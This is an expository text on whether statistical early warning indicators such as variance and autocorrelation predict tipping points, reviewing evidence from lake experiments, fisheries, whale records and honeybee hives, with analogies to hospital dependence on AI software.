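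Another approach is to estimate the system's pull towards its stable state separately from the strength of the shocks. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) presents a method for this that assumes little about how the system works. In simulations, the method could distinguish shifts caused by changing noise from other critical transitions, but its estimates became very uncertain close to the transition.

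A change of instrument can cause a false alarm too. Random measurement error weakens the correlation between successive readings, so a more accurate instrument raises it. If a quantity has a true autocorrelation of 0.8 and half the variance in the record is measurement error, the measured autocorrelation is 0.4. A new instrument that cuts the error variance to a quarter of its old level raises the measured autocorrelation to 0.64. A hospital could produce this effect by replacing a short test of its radiologists with a longer, more accurate one.

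In this example, the measured variance falls from 2 units to 1.25, whereas critical slowing down should raise both statistics. Dakos and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the two move in opposite directions.

#### Smooth change

Real slowing can precede a smooth, reversible change, as it does at a transcritical bifurcation. According to Dakos and colleagues, Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013 that the indicators can detect such changes too.

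A smooth trend can also produce false signs of slowing. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, took 12 simple curves of growth and decay, none of which had a tipping point, and added two kinds of noise to each. They computed the indicators in windows of 500 points along series of 10,000. Variance and autocorrelation both rose clearly in 11 cases. A steepening trend spreads out the values within each window, so it raises variance as well as autocorrelation.

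One of the false alarms came from logistic growth, the S-shaped curve often used for the spread of a new technology. The simulated series began at 1 percent of its ceiling and ended at about 60 percent, just past its steepest point. A hospital's record of rising AI use could look similar. Jäger and Füllsack tried several ways of removing the trend, and each eliminated every false alarm. Removing a trend does not help with the smooth transitions that Kéfi and colleagues described, because in those transitions the recovery itself has slowed.

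### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers often test the indicators by taking a system known to have collapsed and looking for a signal in its past. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this with a mistake in a criminal trial. In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction from a trial in which a mathematics instructor had put the chance of a random person matching the suspect's description at less than one in 12 million. That differs from the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a population of millions, several innocent people might fit the description, and the police had searched for someone who did.

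Researchers also notice collapses because they are unusual. Of the many stable systems that run for a long time, a few collapse by bad luck, and those few enter the literature. To study the effect of this selection, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that dwindle to extinction once they fall below a threshold. They held all conditions constant, so no population was approaching a fold, but 266 still collapsed by chance.

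For each simulated population that collapsed, the researchers took the 500 measurements before the collapse, ending while the population was still above the threshold, and computed Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation. Tau tended to be higher in the collapsed populations than in simulations chosen at random, and many values were significantly higher than in otherwise identical populations that survived. Someone who examined only the collapses would have found evidence of critical slowing down in systems that weren't slowing. A second model, with different equations, showed a similar bias.

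The false signal comes from the collapse itself. A population needs an unlikely run of losses to reach the threshold against the pull of the stable state. Successive values during that run are close together, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises variance. Researchers can't cut the run out, because in a real record they don't know where the stable state was or whether it was moving.

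Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a specific model of an approaching fold to the same records. It gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, because it tests for a narrower pattern than a general rise in variance or autocorrelation. They caution that the bias could still affect this method.

Drake, who had co-led the water-flea experiment, was more hopeful. He suggested that if populations show a distinctive pattern before collapsing by chance, the pattern might be used to forecast those collapses too. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) responded by simulating a system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip. They selected the runs that had strayed unusually far from that state and found the same upward skew. The skew therefore accompanies any large departure from the stable state, including those that end in recovery.

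A chance collapse would be rare, but it would also give little time to act because it would be fast once it began. According to the theory they cite, the wait for an excursion of size L grows in proportion to exp(L²/σ²), while the excursion takes a time proportional to log(L/σ). If the threshold moves from 3σ to 4σ away, the wait becomes about 1,100 times longer, but the excursion takes only about a quarter longer.

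The simulations show that a rising indicator before a known collapse is weak evidence without a comparison group, though they do not show that any particular historical warning was spurious. The yeast and water-flea experiments had a comparison group because the researchers followed every population, whether or not it collapsed. A study of reliance on AI could do the same by enrolling many departments before anyone knows which will become dependent.

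#### Published success rates

In the most extensive count of results, Dakos and colleagues searched two decades of literature and found 229 papers that had applied early warning indicators to real data. Of these, 67.8 percent reported success, 24.7 percent had mixed results, 4.8 percent were inconclusive, and 3.4 percent reported failure. None of the papers in the social sciences, the field closest to human reliance on AI, reported failure.

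Dakos and colleagues call for caution because many of the successes came from simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions, and most of the studies examined cases where a tipping point was already known to have occurred. Journals also favour positive results. Indicators that appeared in few papers tended to have positive records, whereas the most widely used ones, including variance and autocorrelation, had produced every kind of result. This pattern would arise if researchers seldom published new indicators that failed, although an indicator designed for one system may also work better there.

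Nobody knows how many failures went unpublished, but a modest bias against publishing them would make the published success rate misleading. If 40 of every 100 studies succeeded, and journals published all of those but only a third of the 60 failures, then 40 of the 60 published studies, or 67 percent, would be successes. The published share is therefore compatible with a true success rate well below half. That share also leaves out the rate of false alarms, which researchers cannot measure by studying only systems that collapsed.

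### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that someone monitors 1,000 departments, of which 50, or 5 percent, are about to shift into dependence on AI. An indicator catches 70 percent of the coming shifts and wrongly flags 30 percent of the other departments. It therefore raises 35 correct alarms and 285 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged department is about to shift:

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.11.

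About 11 percent of the alarms are right, roughly double the 5 percent base rate of shifts. That might justify a small response, such as testing the staff without AI for a day, but hardly a drastic one, such as withdrawing the software.

In a study where half the departments had shifted, 70 percent of the same indicator's alarms would be right. It would look far better there only because shifts are ten times as common in the study as outside it.

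An observer can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but will then miss more shifts. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, combined several indicators, including some based on the animals' traits as well as their numbers. When they counted a rise of one standard deviation as an alarm, they detected signals up to 16 days ahead, but the false-positive rate was over 50 percent. When they required two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10 percent, and the indicators still caught up to 65 percent of the collapses. If a real monitor of AI reliance did equally well, and 5 percent of the departments it covered were about to shift, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

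#### ROC curves and AUC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible alarm level. The vertical axis gives the share of coming shifts that the indicator catches, and the horizontal axis gives the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the alarm level is so strict that the indicator flags nothing, to the top right, where it is so lax that the indicator flags everything. A useful indicator's curve rises steeply from the bottom left, while guessing gives a straight diagonal line.

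The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the curve in one number. It equals the chance that the indicator ranks a case that later shifted above one that did not. Suppose three departments that later shifted had tau values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four that did not had values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each department in the first group with each in the second gives 12 pairs. The department that shifted has the higher value in nine of them, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect indicator scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the indicator tends to rank cases that did not shift above those that did.

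AUC does not depend on how common shifts are, so researchers can use it to compare studies with different proportions of shifts. For the same reason, it does not measure how often alarms are right. A yes-or-no indicator that catches 70 percent of shifts and wrongly flags 30 percent of other cases has an AUC of 0.70, whether 70 percent of its alarms are right or only 11 percent.

Clarke and colleagues used AUC to test how slowly conditions must change for the indicators to work. They simulated thousands of records approaching a fold and thousands of controls in which conditions stayed the same. Variance and autocorrelation computed over time were useful only when the system's response time was less than about a tenth of the time over which conditions changed. With a poorly chosen window, the limit could fall below a hundredth. Under the one-tenth limit, if a department takes six months to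 readjust after a disruption, its tools and staffing would have to change over five years or more for these indicators to work. Indicators computed from snapshots of independent units kept some skill even when the response time was about as long as the change in conditions.

An AUC also depends on the comparison group. When Clarke and colleagues moved their simulated system away from the fold instead of holding it still, the indicators sometimes still rose significantly. These false alarms were more common in records over time than in snapshots, especially when conditions changed fast. An indicator that can distinguish departments sliding into dependence from departments where nothing is happening may be much worse at distinguishing them from departments that are just adopting new software quickly.

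## The record in lakes

Lakes suit these tests better than most natural systems. A lake has clear boundaries, its microscopic algae reproduce within days, and a similar lake nearby can serve as the comparison group that most studies of collapse lack. Researchers can also experiment on a whole small lake.

Lakes are also a good place to look for tipping points. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list shallow lakes among the classic examples of alternative stable states. In the clear state, plants rooted on the bottom hold the sediment in place and compete with floating algae, which lets through enough light for the plants to keep growing. In the murky state, algae shade out the plants, and loose sediment clouds the water further.

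Deep lakes have a different feedback, which runs through phosphorus, a nutrient that algae need. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, use a model in which phosphorus washes in from the land, sinks into the sediment and partly returns to the water. For a given store in the sediment, the return is proportional to

R = X⁸ / (2.4⁸ + X⁸),

where X is the phosphorus already in the water, in grams per square metre. When X is 1.2, R is only 0.004. If X doubles to 2.4, R jumps to 0.5, and if X doubles again, R reaches 0.996. Past a certain level, then, phosphorus in the water brings up a great deal more from below.

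In this model, only the clear state exists when the yearly inflow is below about 0.52 grams per square metre, and only the murky state exists when it is above about 1.00. Between those values, the lake can be in either state. Once a lake has tipped at the upper threshold, managers have to cut the inflow by 48 percent to make the water clear again.

### Adding bass to Peter Lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in northern Michigan, were one hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike divided it. Peter Lake covers 2.7 hectares and Paul Lake covers 1.7. In the experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) changed Peter Lake and left Paul Lake alone.

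At the start, Peter Lake had only 39 adult largemouth bass and was dominated by small fish that eat animal plankton. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass produced about 1,280 young that year, and as these grew they began to eat the small fish. With fewer small fish, larger plankton animals became more common and grazed on the algae. By mid-August 2010, the small fish, animal plankton and algae in Peter Lake resembled those in Paul Lake, which large bass already dominated.

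The team looked for warnings in chlorophyll, the green pigment in the algae, which are three steps below the bass in the food chain. Floating sensors measured it every five minutes, and the researchers also took daily measurements during three summers. They computed most of the indicators over the preceding 28 days and compared the two lakes.

Variance in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010, and autocorrelation was near 1 at about the same times. Slow fluctuations also began to grow relative to fast ones in late 2008. Paul Lake had the same weather but no comparable signals. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the warnings came more than a year before the transition was complete.

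That lead time is measured to the end of the transition, not its beginning. By July 2009 the bass were multiplying and the food web was already changing, as the researchers acknowledge. Anyone counting fish would have known that something was happening. It is more impressive that the change was also detectable in the algae, which nobody had manipulated directly.

Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal. They controlled the cause and changed it slowly compared with how fast plankton respond. They sampled often and had a reference lake. Earlier experiments in these lakes and a model fitted to Peter Lake gave them a rough idea of what to expect. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* adds that the method requires intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

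Researchers studying reliance on AI might be able to measure it frequently enough, but finding a control like Paul Lake would be harder. If every hospital in a region adopts the same reporting software within a year, researchers will have no department there without the software to compare against.

### Acting on an alarm

The bass experiment left open whether a warning could help anyone prevent a shift. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) describes how a team led by Michael Pace tested this with algal blooms in 2015. An automated alarm system monitored algal pigments and dissolved oxygen. As before, sensors in Peter and Paul Lakes took readings every five minutes.

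From the start of June, the researchers added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day. The phosphorus dose was 3 milligrams per square metre, ten times the natural supply. After 28 days the indicators had crossed the team's preset limits, and the team stopped adding nutrients. According to the University of Virginia, algal growth quickly declined until the lake resembled the unfertilised one. A third lake, which the researchers kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. The university says the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

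This test is stricter than most because the researchers had to act on the data as they arrived, so they couldn't choose the settings afterwards to suit the result. But it was one intervention in one lake, and the evidence for what would have happened without it comes from a different lake. Cutting off the nutrients would probably have curbed the algae even if the theory were wrong about what the indicators mean.

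The easy recovery also raises a question about what kind of shift the team averted. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, examined nine years in which researchers had fertilised Peter Lake. In the springs after those years, phosphorus averaged 13.7 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 13.3 after other years. The lake had returned to its starting state each time, with no sign of hysteresis from one year to the next.

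Batt and colleagues compare the bloom to a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady state gives way to repeating cycles, rather than to a fold. Recovery also slows before a Hopf bifurcation, so the experiment is a fair test of the statistics, but it is weaker evidence that they can warn of a change that is hard to undo.

Phosphorus makes algae grow, but the dose did not fully determine how much grew. In 2014 Peter Lake received almost the same daily dose as in 1993, but it produced far less algae than expected from that dose. The result was similar in 2013. Pace and colleagues found that the water was unusually brown in both 2013 and 2014, and their weekly data linked darker water to less algae.

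#### Repeating the experiment

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six whole-lake fertilisations, counting each lake in each summer separately. Five ended in blooms, and more warnings came before larger blooms. In the published version, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, at least one indicator signalled the peak in every case, between 1 and 57 days before a bloom. A lake manager can do little with one day's warning, but 57 days could be enough to alert the public or reduce the nutrients.

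"At least one indicator" is a lenient standard. If a team watches six independent indicators, each with a 20 percent chance of rising by luck, the chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent. The comparison with a reference lake reduces this problem, because an indicator counted only if it behaved differently from the same indicator in that lake.

A later whole-lake test also measured false alarms. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* combines data from a new fertilisation experiment with data from past years with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. If 5 percent of monitored lakes were heading for a bloom, 12 to 30 percent of such alarms would be correct.

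Autocorrelation did no better than its false-alarm rate, which is a problem for the theory because autocorrelation should have risen along with standard deviation if the lake had been recovering more slowly. Standard deviation can also rise because there is more algae, since a 10 percent fluctuation is larger in absolute terms when the average is higher. A rise of that kind may still be a useful warning, but measuring the amount of algae might work just as well.

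Indicators based on differences across the lake have an equally mixed record. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found warning signals in these indicators before an induced bloom but not in an unfertilised lake. In the later test, spatial standard deviation and Moran's I gave little or no warning.

### Ordinary monitoring records

Most lakes are not measured every five minutes or manipulated in experiments. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested the indicators on the kind of data that monitoring programmes already collect. They chose five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States where experts believed that critical transitions had happened and understood the likely mechanisms. The programmes had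 measured variables such as water clarity and the mass of particular plankton every two weeks or every month. The researchers found 16 abrupt steps in these records and examined the data before each one.

| Indicator | Moved as predicted, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 10 |
| Spectral reddening | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 9 |
| Skewness | 7 |

Overall, 44 percent of the 64 tests failed. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five of the 16 records. When Gsell and colleagues compared the trends with those in artificial records that had no approaching shift, only three of the 64 were significant in more than half of the comparisons.

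At least one of the four indicators moved as predicted in 14 of the 16 records, in some cases years ahead, but that is about what chance alone would produce. Autocorrelation and spectral reddening pointed the same way in every record, so the four indicators amounted to about three separate chances of a match, and three coin tosses produce at least one head seven times out of eight, or 14 times in 16.

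Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators raise false alarms in stable lakes. They also point out that monthly averages combine many generations of algae. Slowing that lasts days or weeks would be hard to see in such data, although they found no relationship between sampling interval and indicator failure in their own data. Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation in the 2015 experiment rose similarly at different time scales, which suggests that five-minute data are not always essential.

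A broader study by Burthe and colleagues (2016) used long-term records from several levels of the food web in six types of aquatic ecosystem. The researchers looked separately for abrupt changes and for periods of rising variance and autocorrelation, then checked whether the rises came before the changes. This avoids the prosecutor's fallacy, because they did not start from the collapses. Allen and Birge report in *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems* that abrupt changes and rising indicators were both common in every system, but that there was very little evidence of a link between them. The indicators often rose when no abrupt change followed, and often did not rise before one. In one case the researchers could rule out chance as the only explanation.

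Some of those abrupt changes may not have been tipping points, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect a warning. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore sorted the changes before testing the indicators. They used plankton records from nine lakes and treated each lake's algae and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 cases.

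For a case to count as a critical transition, plankton levels had to jump abruptly over time and also jump when plotted against temperature and nutrients. They had to cluster around two values, and both high and low levels had to occur under some of the same conditions. Four of the 18 cases met all the criteria. Many of the others had jumped over time but failed the remaining criteria.

The algae in Lake Washington passed the test for a critical transition but the animal plankton did not, although Gsell and colleagues had included a group of animal plankton from that lake among their likely critical transitions. It seems that specialists can disagree about the same part of the food web even in a well-studied lake.

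O'Brien and colleagues tested 21 indicators on 44 plankton records that preceded a critical transition and 242 that did not. They chose the methods of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the lakes with transitions, which nobody could do before the transitions happened. The best general approach combined several plankton records and added new data step by step. It classified 59 percent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

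The next table shows the most consistent indicator, a measure based on the mixture of plankton records with the strongest autocorrelation. It also shows two versions of EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained on simulated transitions, one with the data rescaled first and one without. The last column applies Bayes' rule to a group in which 5 percent of cases are about to shift.

| Indicator and data | Shifts caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Alarms that would be right |
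|---|---|---|---|
| Combined autocorrelation, monthly | 62% | 51% | 6% |
| Combined autocorrelation, yearly | 70% | 48% | 7% |
| EWSNet unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% | 6% |
| EWSNet unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% | 5% |
| EWSNet scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | 3% |
| EWSNet scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 12% |

The unscaled version of EWSNet caught nearly every shift because it flagged nearly everything. With rescaled data, it almost never raised an alarm. The 92 percent figure alone would make the model look excellent.

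These results are weaker evidence against the indicators because O'Brien and colleagues tested individual genera of plankton for signs of a shift in the whole group, and theory predicts that only some genera will slow down. They also did not tune EWSNet to each lake, although its developers recommend doing so. But a lake manager usually doesn't know which genus to watch either, and choosing one properly requires a model of the lake that few managers have.

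The records were also long by workplace standards, with a median of 17 years, or about 200 monthly measurements. A hospital that had tested its radiologists without AI every month since the start of 2024 would have about 36 measurements by the end of 2026.

### Do lakes have alternative stable states?

The indicators' poor record on monitoring data would be expected if most lakes lack a second stable state. O'Brien and colleagues cite two large studies that cast doubt on the idea that lakes have one. A 2023 study led by Davidson found that two equilibria did not help to explain long-term patterns of chlorophyll in shallow lakes. A 2020 meta-analysis led by Hillebrand looked for thresholds in how ecosystems of many kinds respond to environmental pressure and did not find them in the data.

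Spears (2017) argues that researchers who use the indicators in lakes often assume a particular model of the shift and then put too much faith in it. He calls this a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, "the lake changed abruptly because it passed a fold" can't be more probable than "the lake changed abruptly".

Defenders of alternative states can answer that the usual records are poorly suited to finding them. Hysteresis can be seen only when conditions are reversed, and in most long records conditions moved mainly one way. Gsell and colleagues note that a single step is not enough to identify its mechanism, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that some lakes they excluded may not have reversed far enough for hysteresis to appear. The count of four in 18 could therefore be too low.

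Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, argues that neglect of hysteresis has confused the management of polluted lakes. He writes that short experiments in bottles and enclosures miss the slow release of nutrients from sediment and the gradual replacement of species. He trusts long experiments on whole lakes and the histories of lakes that have recovered.

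Sediment can supply a longer history, because the remains of algae settle in layers. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes discuss a lake sediment record with signs of flickering. Real flickering would be stronger evidence for two states than rising variance is, because a lake can only flicker between two states if both exist. But flickering is hard to confirm from sediment, because one layer may blend several years, and a few floods or droughts could leave a similar pattern in a lake with only one stable state.

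The defence is reasonable. It explains why many lakes could have undetected hysteresis, but it doesn't show how many do. The evidence for hysteresis is strongest in particular lakes where researchers know which feedback is involved, and a manager can't assume that another lake works the same way.

O'Brien and colleagues favor measuring stability directly over looking for critical transitions, using methods that estimate how a disturbance to one part of the system affects the others. A loss of stability matters to a manager whether or not there is a second state the system could shift into.

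## The record in fisheries and other animal populations

Governments reset the catch limits for many fish stocks every year, so a warning of collapse would go to people who are already deciding how much fishing to allow. But the data are much poorer than for a small lake. Researchers often have only one number a year for a few decades, and that number may be the catch rather than a count of the animals in the water.

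### Short records and the effects of fishing

If a stable population's yearly numbers are independent and normally distributed, the variance in one 20-year stretch will, by chance alone, be between 0.4 and 2.5 times the variance in the previous stretch 95 percent of the time. As a population nears a fold, its variance reaches 2.5 times its starting value only when 16 percent of the distance to the fold is left, so a real rise could stay within the range of chance for most of the approach. Some records are too short even for this comparison. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*, a study of the fish community off Newfoundland, did not test for rising variance because the data covered too few years before the collapse.

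Catches also depend on how many boats go out, where they fish, what price fishers expect and which rules apply. If a crab fleet stays in port for half a season because prices have fallen, the catch drops even though there are as many crabs as before.

Fishing can also make a population more variable without bringing it closer to a fold. *Fishing elevates variability in the abundance of exploited species* (Hsieh, Reiss and colleagues, 2006) compared fished and unfished species in a 50-year survey of fish larvae off California. The fished species fluctuated more, even after the researchers allowed for differences in life history. Both groups lived in the same water, so a changing ocean is an unlikely explanation. The researchers thought the fished species fluctuated more probably because fishing removes older fish. A stock with many age groups can get through several bad breeding years, while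 a stock of mostly young fish rises and falls with each year's breeding. A radiology department that has lost its older radiologists might become more erratic for a similar reason, whether or not it is near a tipping point.

### Crabs and shrimp in Alaska

Starting in the 1970s, a series of crab and shrimp fisheries collapsed in the Gulf of Alaska and the Bering Sea. *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska* (Litzow, Meuter and Urban, 2013) examined catch records from 14 fisheries, 12 of which had collapsed. The records totaled 278 years, or about 20 per fishery. The researchers measured how much catches differed from place to place within each year, rather than how much they varied over time. To do this, they compared the areas into which the state divides its waters for reporting, on average 42 per fishery.

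Catches became more uneven before the collapses. When the 12 collapsing fisheries were pooled, the increase in unevenness was detectable one to four years ahead, and the trend differed significantly from that in the two fisheries that did not collapse, though two is a very small comparison group. Individually, only four of the 12 had a statistically significant increase, so a manager watching a single stock would probably have had no clear warning. A hospital group could pool its radiology departments in the same way, but the pooled signal would show only that departments were weakening in general, not which ones were in trouble.

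Two other results don't fit critical slowing down. Skewness did not rise before the collapses, and variability in Alaska stayed high, although it should fall again once a population has settled into its new state. Litzow and colleagues conclude that fishing explains the uneven catches better than slower recovery does. Boats could, for example, empty the best grounds first, leaving some areas bare while others still gave good catches.

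The result also depended on whether the researchers compared areas or vessels. In a conference talk on the project, *Rising variance as a leading indicator of tipping points in marine ecosystems*, they reported that differences among areas grew before the collapses but differences among vessels did not. They still recommended spatial variability to managers as an indicator. A statistic can be a useful warning whatever makes it rise, but if slower recovery is not the cause, the theory gives no reason to expect it to work in another fishery.

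### Cod and hysteresis

Cod and other bottom-dwelling fish in the Northwest Atlantic collapsed in the 1990s. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* describes few signs of recovery 30 years into a fishing moratorium, and gives hysteresis as the prevailing explanation. Adult cod eat smaller fish, some of which eat young cod. In the proposed feedback, plentiful adults protect their young by keeping these smaller fish scarce, but when adults are few, the smaller fish multiply and eat more of the young.

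A long delay in recovery is weak evidence of hysteresis on its own. A stock that has fallen to 1 percent of its former size and then grows by 10 percent a year takes 48 years to return to that size, even with no second stable state. Better evidence would be a stock that stopped growing at a low level even though fishing had ended and other conditions were as good as before.

Other cod stocks have had different histories. Litzow and colleagues pointed out in their talk that the shift from cod to its prey on the Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, did not last. North Sea cod remains depleted, and Bloecker reports in a dissertation on regime shifts that policies to reduce fishing have had limited success. In the Gulf of Alaska, a series of marine heat waves reduced Pacific cod to the lowest abundance on record, according to *‘The fish that stop’* (2025), and the fishery closed in 2020. The heat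 waves were an outside shock, so fluctuations in the cod population may have given no warning of the decline.

These differences affect how to interpret the indicators' failures. In *Early warning signals, nonlinearity, and signs of hysteresis in real ecosystems* (2016), Litzow and Mary Hunsicker argued that researchers should look for evidence of nonlinear behaviour and hysteresis before expecting the indicators to work, much as O'Brien and colleagues later did with lakes. But a manager who has to establish hysteresis first can't use the indicators as a substitute for understanding the stock.

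### Body size in whales

Counts of whales are unreliable, but whalers measured the animals they killed. Clements, Blanchard and colleagues used these twentieth-century records in *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse of whale stocks* (2017). The average length of caught whales fell by as much as 4 metres over 70 years. Warning signals were detectable up to 40 years before the global collapse of whale stocks, and combining body size with abundance reduced the length of record needed and the risk of false alarms.

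The result supports the earlier laboratory work by Clements and Ozgul, in which traits also improved the warnings. However, much of the new information came from a decline in average size. Whalers preferred large animals, so the decline may have reflected the progress of the hunt more than any loss of the population's ability to recover. It could still have been an excellent reason to stop whaling, even without a theory of tipping points.

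### Whether a warning comes in time

Forty years is a long warning, but how much notice managers need depends on what they have to change. Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock studied this in 2009 with a model of a sport fishery in northern Wisconsin, described in Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009). Large fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones, so the lake can settle with either group dominant. Angling can tip the lake toward small fish by removing adult large fish. Building houses along the shore can do the same by removing trees that would otherwise fall into the water and shelter the young.

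Managers can cut angling quickly, and in the model they could do so as late as 10 years into the shift and still prevent a permanent change. Restoring the shoreline takes decades, so they had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started.

It may seem odd that anyone can avert a shift after it has begun. The simple fold equation shows how. Just past the fold, the old stable state has gone, but the pull away from its former position is still weak, so the system lingers there. Let ε be the distance past the fold. The system then moves according to

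dx/dt = −ε − x².

Suppose that the return rate was 1 at the start, which puts the original unstable threshold at x = −0.5. If managers restore the original conditions at once, they succeed as long as x has not yet fallen below −0.5. Starting from x = 0, where the stable state disappeared, the time available is

T = arctan(0.5/√ε) / √ε.

If conditions stop past the fold by 1 percent of their original distance from it, ε is 0.0025 and T is about 29 times the original recovery time. At 25 percent, T is about 4 times the original recovery time. Managers who can reverse the cause only gradually have less time than this, because the system keeps deteriorating while conditions improve.

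The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) reports that the indicators in the fishery model rose strongly only once the shift was under way. Reducing angling could still help at that point if managers acted very fast, but it was usually too late to restore shoreline habitat. Carpenter reached the same conclusion in Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009), saying of lost habitat that "it takes too long to grow the trees".

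Suppose that building moves a lake steadily towards a fold, which it reaches after 100 years. Under the square-root law, variance is only 49 percent above its starting value when 45 years are left. Two 20-year records can easily differ by that much by chance.

Biggs and colleagues suggested that researchers define critical levels of an indicator instead of waiting for it to change. The abstract that Landscape Partnership reproduces also introduces a spectral density ratio as an indicator for this purpose. With a fixed level, managers would not need a long healthy baseline, but the level would have to mean the same thing in different systems. Autocorrelation seems unlikely to meet that requirement, because it can be high even in a lightly fished population.

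Even fast action may not be enough where past damage continues to affect an ecosystem. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on a model of a lake polluted by nutrients and found that managers needed at least 20 years' warning, even if they intervened rapidly and intensively. Delay after a shift can also prolong recovery. *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2020) describes a different lake model in which restoration took nearly 40 years when a policy took effect five years after the tipping point, because the feedbacks keeping the lake murky had strengthened in the meantime.

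A hospital can change its reporting software or rules within weeks, much as a fishery can limit angling. Experienced readers, like the trees, take years to replace. If a department depends on the software because too few people learned to write reports unaided, withdrawing it will not fix the shortage. Managers would have to start training replacements years before the tipping point, so an indicator that rose sharply only in the final months would be of little help.

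### Honeybee colonies

The November 2026 honeybee study by Proverbio and colleagues took the indicators from theory to real hives. It began with a published diagram of the influences on a single bee's health, such as nutrition, parasites and immunity. The reinforcing loops in the diagram allow two stable states and a fold. But every reliable way of measuring a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can track one bee's recovery.

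They therefore turned to whole colonies. In their main model, a queen lays eggs, hive bees become foragers, and foragers die. As the foragers' death rate rises, the colony shrinks until, at a critical rate, it dies out. This is a transcritical bifurcation, which also occurs in two more detailed models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees. Recovery should slow as the colony approaches the critical rate, but the colony also shrinks steadily, so its average size already gives a warning.

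The researchers then tested how much data they would need to detect the slowing. They simulated the colony at ten death rates, holding each one constant, and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one level to the next. With one year of data per level, neither indicator gave a persistent, statistically significant signal, no matter how often the researchers sampled. Signals emerged with about 1,600 days per level, as long as the measurements were less than 100 days apart. Ten such levels add up to about 44 years of data, and the simulated colony had no seasons. Real colonies infested with the mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within one or two years.

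The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. The researchers treated five against mites and left the other five, 4 kilometres away, untreated. All the treated colonies survived, but four of the untreated ones collapsed. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Healthy bees keep a summer hive near 35°C, so temperature is a rough proxy for the colony's strength.

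Proverbio and colleagues used only the data available up to each date, as a beekeeper would have to. They measured how well each indicator's trend separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The mean temperature was expected to fall before a collapse.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
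| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |
| Spectral slope | not tested | 0.50 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but they also often rose in the hives that survived. Someone looking back at only the collapsed hives could have mistaken the rise for a successful warning.

Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators. With four collapses and six survivors, and one score per hive, guessing would produce AUCs with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. Every figure in the table is within one standard deviation of 0.5, so the study can't show that mean temperature beats variance, or even that it beats guessing. Proverbio and colleagues likewise treat the scores as descriptive. The mites were also almost perfectly correlated with the outcome, so an indicator that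 merely detected mites would have appeared to predict collapse.

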